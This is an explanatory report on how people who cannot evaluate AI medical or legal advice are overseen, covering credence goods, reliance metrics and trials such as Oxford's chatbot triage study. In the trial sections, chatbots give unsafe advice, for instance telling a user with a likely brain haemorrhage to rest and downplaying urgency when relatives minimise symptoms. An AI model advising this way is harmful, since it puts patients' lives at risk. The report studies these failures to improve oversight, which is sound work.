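# Oversight when the person receiving AI advice cannot evaluate it

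## What it means to be unable to check advice

Many people now act on medical, legal and business advice from AI systems without the training to judge whether it is right. These lay users include, for example, patients with new symptoms and farmers with failing crops. Proposals for keeping AI safe often rely on human oversight, in which people watch a system's output and step in when it goes wrong. This works only if someone watching can recognise an error. Lay users often cannot, so someone else has to check the advice or it goes unchecked.

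*What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a 2026 study by the British law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, describes a participant who asked a chatbot for "a script for me to say on the phone". A bailiff had contacted the participant about council tax (the British local property tax) on a home they had left months earlier. If the script mistakenly conceded a debt that the participant did not owe, they might not notice, because a wrong script reads as smoothly as a right one. The bailiff would have no reason to point out an error in the bailiff's own favour, and the participant might pay without ever learning of the mistake.

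### The user and the overseer

Most discussions of human oversight are about people who can evaluate the AI's output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), for example, illustrates its framework with software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The framework has a task layer, where people do a job with the AI, and an oversight layer, where people watch the job and intervene. In the example, everyone in both layers can read a scan, because radiologists use the software and a senior radiologist audits the results. The same radiologist can also work in both layers, as when they correct the AI's draft report on a patient.

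An overseer here is the person or body whose job is to detect and correct an AI system's errors, whether or not they also use the system. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot while staff monitor the conversation for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide. The patient is the user and the staff are the overseers.

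Ditz and colleagues draw on earlier work to list four things an overseer needs. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the system and the consequences of stepping in. Causal power means being able to change what happens. An overseer also needs self-control, which fatigue or threats can undermine, and fitting intentions, meaning the will to do the job properly. The caller with the script has causal power, because anyone can put a script down, and fitting intentions, because nobody has a stronger motive to get the call right. The caller's self-control is less certain, since participants in the JUSTICE study described feeling "lost and powerless". But the caller lacks epistemic access, and a warning at the bottom of the screen to double-check the answer does not provide it.

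Gaube and colleagues add that oversight has to be deliberate: an organisation must designate people for it and train them. By that standard the phone call had no overseer at all, unless one stood somewhere further back. The candidates are these:

- A professional, such as a doctor who reads the AI's answer before the patient does. This can catch a single error in time, but it uses up the hours that the AI was supposed to save.
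- The organisation that offers the service, for instance a clinic or an advice charity. Its staff can watch conversations as they happen, or read a sample of them later.
- The developer, who can look for patterns of error across very many users and retrain the system. The developer seldom learns how any one case turned out.
- A regulator, who can set standards and demand evidence that a system meets them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.
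- A court, which can examine one piece of advice at length, after the harm, and only if the injured person has realised that the advice was to blame.

Gaube and colleagues similarly divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. Real-time overseers can halt or change a single output before it does harm. Developers in the systemic layer mostly work from accumulated data, and their fixes protect later users.

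### Credence goods and licensing

The caller's problem is much older than AI. Economists sort goods by how easily a buyer can judge them. A shopper can inspect a coat before buying it, and a diner can judge a restaurant after one meal. With a credence good, the buyer cannot judge the quality even after using it. A patient who recovers, for example, cannot tell whether the treatment worked or the illness would have passed anyway. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) lists medical, legal and financial services among the main examples of credence goods.

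The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in medicine in the *American Economic Review* in 1963. Patients are largely buying information from doctors, and they cannot judge its value without already having it. They also learn little from experience, because severe illness is too infrequent. Arrow argued that patients' ignorance matters because they do not know the consequences of what they buy. Buyers hardly ever know how a product is made, but for most products this is harmless because they know what it will do for them.

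Arrow argued that when a market fails in this way, other institutions tend to develop to fill the gap. Society expects doctors to behave differently from salesmen. In 1963, at least, doctors hardly advertised or competed openly on price, and they were supposed to give advice about further treatment without regard to self-interest. Licensing limits who may practise, and its defenders say it guarantees a minimum of quality. Patients still can't check the advice themselves, so they rely on medical schools and licensing boards, which can judge a doctor's competence in a way that patients can't.

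Arrow saw drawbacks to licensing. It restricts supply, raises prices and narrows the range of quality on offer, so a patient who would settle for cheaper, worse care cannot buy it. A free chatbot arguably restores that cheaper option, and there is demand for it. About 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional help with it, according to *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, a June 2026 statement from the Legal Services Board, which supervises the regulators of lawyers there. The Board also points out that a solicitor's client has professional oversight and an established complaints process, while someone who uses an AI legal tool directly may have neither. A review of 234 documents from 70 organisations found almost no standards written for AI legal tools that consumers use themselves, according to the Board's summary of the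 underlying research (Legal Services Board, 2026). Of the standards the review did find, 58% were guidance that nobody enforces.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested how verification and liability affect an experimental market in which consumers do not know what treatment they need. Consumers had either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability. Experts could diagnose the problem perfectly, then chose between an expensive treatment that solves both problems and a cheap one that solves only the small one. In the basic version, they could charge for the expensive treatment even if they provided the cheap one. When large language models played both sides and experts faced no liability, no transactions succeeded because the AI experts set aggressive prices and the AI consumers distrusted them. Human experts did better, partly because many were more honest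 than self-interest would predict. The human markets improved when experts were liable for solving the problem, but not when consumers could verify which treatment they had received.

The experiment applies only partly to AI advice. Its experts never misdiagnose, so every bad outcome is a form of cheating, and the literature on credence goods is mostly about cheating. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer about council tax may simply be mistaken, in which case no one in the conversation knows the answer is wrong. Consumers cannot tell error from cheating, so Arrow's remedies are still the natural comparison. However, a liability rule works on an expert who knows the truth and needs a reason to act on it. When the problem is honest error, liability has to give the developer or the organisation behind the service a reason to look for errors beforehand.

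### How many people ask, and how far they trust the answers

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. An earlier survey of more than 5,500 adults by West Health (2026) and Gallup found that one in four US adults, or about 66 million people, had ever asked AI for health advice. In May 2026 KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years before.

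It is less clear whether people with little schooling ask less often. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of college graduates used chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people with no education beyond high school. The KFF poll, which asked about monthly use, found about three in ten at every level of education. In a separate poll in February and March, KFF (2026) surveyed people who had used AI for health in the past year. Among those with household incomes below $40,000, a third gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Some of these people would presumably get no advice at all without the chatbot.

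The best figures on legal problems are British. In the JUSTICE survey, 16.3% of the 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the past two years had used a chatbot for help with it. Chatbot users used 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and only 6% relied on the chatbot alone. They were less likely than the others to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%). Some who did have a solicitor used the chatbot to check the solicitor's work.

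People who use AI for advice tend to trust it more than people who don't. In KFF's winter poll, 69% of those who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 66.9% of British adults trust chatbots at least somewhat on health and 69.0% on legal matters, though they trust experts more. The 2,002 respondents came from an online panel and were probably more comfortable with technology than the country as a whole.

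People's satisfaction with advice is little evidence that their trust is deserved. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of people who use chatbots for health consider the information at least somewhat helpful. But health information is a credence good, and people who cannot tell good advice from bad will find a fair amount of bad advice helpful. Confidence is weak evidence too. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false health information when it came from AI, and 80% when it came from a doctor. If Arrow is right, few patients can judge what a doctor tells them, so the higher figure more likely reflects trust in doctors than an ability to spot their errors.

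Following up with another source is a better safeguard. In the winter poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health said they later saw a doctor or other provider, but about four in ten did not. A web search is also a weaker second opinion than it used to be, because search engines now often put an AI-written summary at the top.

### Measuring reliance

To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers need questions with known answers. In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, then answers again. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes appropriate reliance as avoiding both, which requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and be willing to act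 on the difference.

Schemmer and colleagues turned this into two ratios in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. Both ratios exclude questions that the person and the AI both got right, because agreement on those questions doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person adopts the AI's answer.
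- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person keeps their own answer.

An invented example shows how they work. A user and an AI both answer 100 questions:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right at first | 50 | 10 |
| User wrong at first | 30 | 10 |

Alone, the user gets 60 questions right and the AI gets 80. The user then sees the AI's answers. Of the 30 questions only the AI got right, the user switches to the AI's answer on 24, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 24/30 = 0.8. Of the 10 only the user got right, the user keeps their own answer on 4, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 4/10 = 0.4. Both got the same 50 questions right, so the user's final score is 50 + 24 + 4 = 78.

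The advice raised the user's score from 60 to 78, but the user could have scored 80 by copying every answer without reading the questions. A perfect judge of the advice would have scored 90. Of the 12 points the user missed, 6 were lost by rejecting good advice and 6 by accepting bad advice.

Another measure, calibrated trust, is the rate at which a person accepts correct advice minus the rate at which they accept incorrect advice. Zero means the person cannot tell the two apart. On the 40 questions where exactly one party was right, the user in the example accepts 80% of the correct advice and 60% of the incorrect advice, so their calibrated trust is 20 percentage points.

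*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both ratios in 46 physicians, nearly all of them fully trained. The physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI tool that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR 64.6%, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But when the tool was wrong, whether they kept a correct first answer depended largely on the citations. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the tool's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. These physicians could read the medical literature, so a patient seems unlikely to do better with the same citations.

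### When deference is the best policy

Suppose that a user cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones at all. The user still accepts some answers and rejects others, perhaps because of their tone or length, but the choice has nothing to do with who is right. Let *a* be the share of answers accepted, *p* the AI's accuracy and *u* the user's own. On the accepted questions the user is right with probability *p*, and on the rest with probability *u*. Overall accuracy is therefore

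*a·p* + (1 − *a*)·*u*, which equals *u* + *a*·(*p* − *u*).

The user's expected accuracy is a linear function of *a*, the share of the AI's answers they accept. The best policy is therefore to accept every answer if the AI is more accurate than the user, and none if it is less accurate. Suppose the AI's accuracy *p* is 0.8 and the user's accuracy *u* is 0.6. A user who accepts half the answers, thinking this is careful, scores 0.7, because each rejection replaces an answer that has an 80% chance of being right with one that has a 60% chance.

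Following an AI without checking it can therefore be sensible, and not all such behaviour is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unexamined. But deference doesn't remove the AI's own errors. The user who accepts everything gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and can't reduce that number, because doing so requires knowing which 20 answers are wrong. Scalable oversight, the research problem of supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors, starts from the same inability to identify errors.

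Real users usually have some discernment, but it may not be enough. In the worked example, the user accepted 30 of the 40 answers on which exactly one party was right. Accepting the same number at random would have given a final score of 75, so discernment added 3 correct answers. Second-guessing the AI beats copying it only if the user rejects more wrong answers than right ones. Here the user rejected 4 wrong answers and 6 right ones, so copying would have scored higher. At a RAIR of 0.8, the user would have needed an RSR above 0.6 to beat copying. This condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good answers to lose.

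By Chanda and colleagues' counts, the AI tool was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians, who used their own judgement as well, scored 82.6%, about five points lower than if they had copied every answer. These were exam-style questions, which leave out information that a clinic has. Still, if trained doctors can lower their score by overruling an AI, telling patients to use their own judgement is doubtful advice.

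Accepting everything the AI says is the right policy only if *p* is greater than *u*, and a lay user is badly placed to know whether it is. Finding out *p* means marking the AI's answers, which the user cannot do, so somebody else has to measure it and publish the result, much as a licensing board vouches for doctors whom patients could not assess themselves. The measurement must also reflect how ordinary people use the AI. In an Oxford trial, chatbots did far better on written medical cases by themselves than members of the public did with the chatbots' help. The value of *u* depends on what the person would do without the AI. Someone who cannot afford a doctor may have a low *u*, and so good reason to follow even a mediocre system.

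So far every error has counted the same. But a needless trip to the hospital wastes an afternoon, while staying at home with a heart attack can be fatal. If we measure harm instead of accuracy, the line stays straight but its slope can reverse. Suppose the AI's 20 errors do 10 units of harm each and the user's 40 errors do only 2 each. Following the AI then does 200 units of harm and ignoring it does 80, even though the AI is right more often.

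Lay users can also take into account that some errors are worse than others. One example is the choice of disposition, meaning the level of care a person seeks, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, advice to stay at home is worth following only if the chance that it is wrong is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. An AI that is right 95% of the time when it advises staying at home does not meet that standard. Advice to go in is worth following if the chance of a real emergency is above the same 2%, even though most such trips will turn out to be unnecessary. The all-or-nothing rule then applies separately to each kind of advice, and users can see which kind they have received without knowing whether it is right.

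A patient who follows this rule accepts every warning and no reassurance. That is safe for the patient, but the AI can't reduce doctor visits, because patients it tells to stay at home see a doctor anyway. Patients can rely on the AI's reassurance only if somebody has shown that it is wrong less than 2% of the time, or if somebody with medical training reviews the individual case before the patient acts.

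## A trial of chatbots for people deciding whether to see a doctor

A chatbot can do well on written medical cases and still be of little use to the person using it. The best evidence is a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK invented medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where they would go for care. Three groups used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The people with chatbots were worse than the control group at naming a possible cause and no better at choosing where to go.

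### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). In the haemorrhage scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The doctors deliberately included irrelevant facts, such as that he is studying electrical engineering, because real patients also have to work out which facts matter.

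The doctors rewrote each scenario until all three agreed on the right disposition, which could be self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors then read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers combined these lists and counted every condition on them as relevant.

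Participants in the chatbot groups used one of three models. The researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4o because it had many users, and Meta's Llama 3 because other companies can download it and build medical products on it. The third, Cohere's Command R+, searches the internet before it answers. Each participant played the patient in at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS website.

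Participants had to say which healthcare service they needed, and only the doctors' choice counted as correct. They also had to name every condition they thought relevant. This answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list, even alongside wrong guesses. The researchers also put the scenarios and both questions directly to the models.

### Where the correct answers dropped out

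| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversation with participants, they did so in about 69%, which suggests that participants often failed to give the models information they needed. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers, and fewer than 34.5% of their answers included a relevant condition. More than half of the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% therefore came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that no more than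 about 48% of the control group's answers included one.

Participants were poor at picking out the correct suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% were correct. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so their own judgement added less than five percentage points. If everything they listed came from the chatbot, they kept roughly two thirds of the correct suggestions and 56% of the incorrect ones. Their calibrated trust, the difference between these rates, was therefore about 13 points.

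The trial can't show why a participant left out a correct suggestion. Some may have considered the condition and rejected it, while others may have overlooked it in a long reply. Participants also didn't record an answer before consulting the chatbot, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from the results.

Participants, like the physicians who answered questions about skin disease, would have scored higher by copying. Someone who wrote down every condition the chatbot named would have scored between 66% and 73%, about double what participants scored. This is partly because the marking was generous to long lists. But a longer list can also help a real patient, since someone whose list includes a brain haemorrhage has a reason to go to hospital. The doctors had marked the most serious conditions as "red flags", and the control group was 1.57 times as likely as the chatbot users to name one.

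Both the models and the participants often chose the wrong disposition. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. Chatbot users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Guessing would have scored 20%. Copying the models' answers would have helped less here, because those answers were often wrong. GPT-4o alone scored 64.7%, so someone who followed it exactly would have been wrong about one time in three. Llama 3 alone scored 48.8%, not significantly better than its users.

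All four groups also tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Accepting only a chatbot's warnings does not protect a patient when the chatbot fails to give one. Developers arguably have an incentive to make chatbots overcautious, which could send many people to hospital needlessly. Bean and colleagues, however, found no significant evidence that the chatbots pushed people towards more urgent care.

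The control group did better at naming conditions, but the groups did not differ significantly on dispositions, which determine whether a patient gets care in time. Bean and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude on their project page that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

### Thirty conversations

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine did not. For instance, one participant given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

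Two participants described the haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the participant who got the right advice said that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, so a doctor would also take that message more seriously. However, a doctor who received the other message would ask how the headache had started. A lay user may not know that this detail matters, and the participant who was told to rest could not see what GPT-4o had told the other participant.

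The models also made mistakes that had nothing to do with missing information. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer first, then added incorrect ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. A participant in Britain could spot that error much more easily than a wrong diagnosis.

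Some participants got past the models' mistakes. In a conversation about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant redirected it and reached a correct conclusion. Another participant held back some symptoms and later used them to test the model's suggestions. This is a sensible check for someone without medical training, because a correct diagnosis should also explain the symptoms the participant held back. But withholding symptoms also makes the model's first suggestions more likely to be wrong.

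Other participants based their choice on how the chatbot came across. One said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could tell them. Thirty conversations are too few to show how common any of this is.

Participants were more confident on average in their correct choices of care than in their incorrect ones, so they had some sense of when they were right. But people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although their choices were no better.

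### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often measure a chatbot's accuracy with exam questions, because these are cheap and easy to mark. Bean and colleagues checked whether exam scores would have predicted the results of their trial. They gave the three models 236 medical licensing questions about the relevant conditions, taken from the MedQA collection. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. But these scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

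An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, but a patient has to decide which facts to mention and then what to do with the reply. Exams test neither step, so a developer could keep improving a model's exam score without making its users any safer.

Another cheap way to test a chatbot is to have a second AI play the patient. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o the scenarios, told it to behave like a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than the human participants did. They chose the correct disposition in 57.3%.

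The simulated patients' results also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right disposition either in all ten attempts or in none. Their scores were only weakly related to those of the human participants. With GPT-4o as the adviser, for example, people scored only about three points higher on a scenario where the simulated patients scored ten points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

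These comparisons are imprecise because they use only ten scenarios per model. A better simulation might also match real patients more closely. Telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge does not remove that knowledge, so it still tends to mention the symptoms that matter. Until someone shows that simulated patients omit the same information as real ones, a good result with them is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for the public.

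### Invented patients and old models

The trial has two obvious weaknesses. Nobody in it was ill, and its models are old.

The participants were paid £2.25 to read about symptoms that they did not have. Real patients are frightened or in pain, which may make them type less carefully, but they can also feel where the pain is and answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and they have a much stronger reason to read the whole reply. So the trial could have made chatbots look either better or worse than they are. Chatbot users and the control group received the same payment, so low motivation alone doesn't easily explain why the chatbot users did worse. But it may have hurt them more, because explaining symptoms to a chatbot takes more effort than typing a few words into a search engine.

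Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. The models on sale in December 2026 are much more capable, and the researchers describe their results as a lower bound on what newer models could achieve. But they also point out that a higher score on medical questions may not help real users. Without a user, Llama 3 scored highest of the three models at naming conditions, at 99.2%, but people using it named one less than 34.5% of the time.

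A better model could help by asking for the missing symptoms and by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list. A single recommendation is an improvement if it is nearly always right. But when it is wrong, the user sees no alternative that might make them hesitate.

No one seems to have repeated the trial with human participants and 2026 models. The closest trial is a Chinese one from 2025, whose registration is republished on the website Syfrah (2025). It was designed for 6,360 participants, who each read one of 48 short cases and then used either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. They gave a diagnosis and chose a level of care both before and after using the tool, so the data could distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance, which the Oxford trial could not do. The trial ended in July 2025, but the registration contains no results.

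Later studies have mostly tested models without new human users. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), for example, rates how well the models communicated in the longest Oxford conversations for two of the scenarios, using criteria adapted from assessments of doctors.

Researchers have also disagreed about how to test newer systems. In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough, advising an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours when patients needed an emergency department. When the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

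*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responds that the exam-style format of that test may have caused some of the errors. The researchers gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, first in an exam-style format and then as ordinary patient messages. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%. The objection is reasonable, because a model that must choose from fixed options cannot ask a question or explain its doubts. But the researchers wrote the patient messages, and the Oxford participants often left out facts that researchers would be likely to include, so accuracy with real patients may be lower than 70.1%.

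Earlier research is inconclusive. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, reports that the accuracy of symptom-checking apps ranged from 11.5% to around 90%. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews tools that patients use before they contact a clinic. It found only four studies, all of tools that followed fixed rules instead of using machine learning.

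A study by Cotte and colleagues of an AI symptom-checking platform had a more favourable result. Cheng (2026), who summarised the study for the website 2 Minute Medicine, reports that the platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare. The study looked at both the care patients intended to seek and the care they actually sought, which a trial with invented patients cannot do.

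### What patients leave out

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and a description a clinician could act on. The patient may be vague, play the problem down or already have settled on the wrong explanation.

The main example is a patient who types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". ChatGPT replied with advice to sip fluids and eat bland food, then a list of warning signs, and finally some questions, including one about major medical conditions. A patient who answers that they have a "sugar problem", have skipped an insulin injection and are breathing strangely may have diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. But a patient who feels very ill might stop reading after the advice about food, conclude that they have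 food poisoning and go to bed.

Doctors deal with this problem by taking a history. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new patients in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot can also ask questions, but it has to ask them before it gives reassuring advice.

To see whether current models do this, Hua and colleagues wrote four cases in which the patient's first message sounds harmless or is unclear, and the danger emerges later. In July 2026 they tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on these cases. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply included advice on managing the problem at home before the patient had answered any questions. For example, all three models responded to a sore leg with advice for a muscle strain before any questions about a possible blood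 clot. The patient had a swollen calf after a long journey and was taking hormonal contraception, both of which make a clot more likely.

The exception was a patient who wrote that their chest hurt. All three models began their replies with emergency warning signs and questions. The models therefore seem to respond cautiously when a message sounds alarming, but a patient who doesn't realise their symptoms are serious is unlikely to write an alarming message.

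Hua and colleagues then gave the models a short instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change the assessment of urgency, correct any unsafe plan, recommend a level of care and write a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before asking questions, and 10 of the 12 conversations included a summary, compared with none before.

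The instruction did not always get the models to ask the right question. In the vomiting case, only one of the three asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply with the instruction, and none did without it. Once the patient had stated a dangerous plan, the models usually corrected it even without the instruction. They did so in eight of nine cases without it and in all nine with it.

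In this small demonstration, Hua and colleagues chose four cases to illustrate the problem and ran each one once per model and condition. No real patients took part, and in some additional runs an AI played the patient, a method the Oxford results give reason to distrust. Still, the experiment suggests that part of the problem is easy to fix, and that the fix should come from developers, because they can change the instructions for every patient at once and patients can't be expected to volunteer a fact whose importance they don't understand.

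### When the model asks the questions

Google tested this idea on a much larger scale. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) offered an AI symptom interview to US users of the Fitbit health app between June 2025 and April 2026. The 13,917 participants described their own symptoms rather than playing a part, as the Oxford participants had. At the end, the system gave them a list of possible diagnoses.

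Breda and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the system:

- The basic version was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with an instruction to stick to health topics. The participant led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot.
- A fixed version asked a set list of the questions that doctors use to take a history, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse.
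- A flexible version used the same list but could skip questions that were irrelevant.
- A version with live updates chose its own questions and gave its best guesses after every reply.
- The last version also chose its own questions but gave its diagnoses only at the end.

All four versions that led the interview were more accurate than the basic one, by about 28% on average. A diagnosis counted as accurate if the correct condition was among the first five on the system's list. The two versions that used doctors' standard questions were accurate in 77.5% of cases and the two that chose their own in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Having the model ask questions therefore seems to matter a good deal more than where the questions come from.

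The system also compared well with clinicians. Two clinicians read each of 517 conversations and wrote their own lists of diagnoses. Another clinician, who did not know who had written which list, ranked the AI's list first in more than half of the cases, compared with the third expected by chance. But the two clinicians who wrote lists had only the AI's conversations to work from, while in a clinic they would have asked their own questions and examined the patient.

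The comparison of accuracy also depends on diagnoses that participants reported themselves after seeing a healthcare provider. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported one. They were similar to the rest in age, gender and weight. But a person who stayed at home because the system's list made a problem look minor would have no diagnosis to compare with the list. The study therefore could not detect the error that matters most for someone deciding whether to see a doctor.

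The study's main results concern the system's diagnoses, not the participants' decisions. Breda and colleagues do not report whether people chose a better level of care after an interview than after an ordinary chat, or show whether participants could pick the correct diagnosis from the list. The Oxford participants did little better than chance at picking the correct diagnosis from about two suggestions per conversation, and a list of five gives a lay user more to choose from.

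Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford participants' poor performance largely to the incomplete or misleading information they gave the models. A good interview would solve most of that problem, but more than half of the Oxford loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. SymptomAI is good evidence that a model can get more information from a patient by leading the interview, but it doesn't show whether the patient then makes a better decision.

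### Preparing for an appointment

A chatbot can also help people who have already decided to see a doctor. This use is safer because a clinician will hear about the problem before the patient acts on most of the advice. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this use in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, with 802 adults in the United States who used Google's health app. Some used a chatbot given minimal instructions, and the others used the same model with instructions to ask about the patient's situation, explain what to expect at the visit, suggest questions for the clinician and write a summary.

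After the conversation, 73.8% of people who used the structured version felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the ordinary chatbot. The shares who felt confident about what to ask were 81.4% and 67.1%. Independent clinicians reviewed 272 completed conversations and judged 67.2% of the structured ones comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the ordinary ones. They rated the medical safety of both versions highly.

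These figures come from the more committed participants. Of the 5,960 people who enrolled, 1,656 started using the system, and participants completed the full preparation in only 58% of the analysed conversations. Tan and colleagues followed up after two weeks to ask whether people had used the suggested topics at their appointment, but received answers about only 95 conversations, and it remains unknown whether patients got better care.

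The participants' ratings were also a poor guide to the clinicians'. Tan and colleagues looked for at least a moderate correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations and found no significant one, though a weaker relationship could still exist. A developer who improved such a system using only patients' ratings could easily make patients feel better prepared without improving the parts that a clinician would check.

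## Experiments on noticing wrong medical advice

When a chatbot gives a patient wrong advice and no one else reviews it, the patient has to notice the error. The Oxford trial couldn't measure how often patients do. Other researchers have tested this more directly by asking people to judge answers of known quality. In a study from MIT, people rated poor AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. In a more recent European survey, people believed most of the accurate answers and relatively few of the inaccurate ones. Much of the difference probably comes from how obvious the errors were.

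### The MIT study

For *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 medical questions from HealthTap, an online service where registered doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, so it was already old when the paper came out, and it is far weaker than anything patients use in 2026.

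In the preprint *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), four doctors from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. A yes earned three points, a maybe earned two, and a no earned one. Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy. By this measure, 44% of the answers were low accuracy.

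The researchers then recruited 300 people online, 100 for each of three experiments. Each person read ten questions with one answer each. The answers came from a pool of 30 written by doctors, 30 high-accuracy answers from the AI and 30 low-accuracy ones.

In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than tossing a coin, and they were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. In another, they rated the answers without knowing who had written them:

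| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Found it trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
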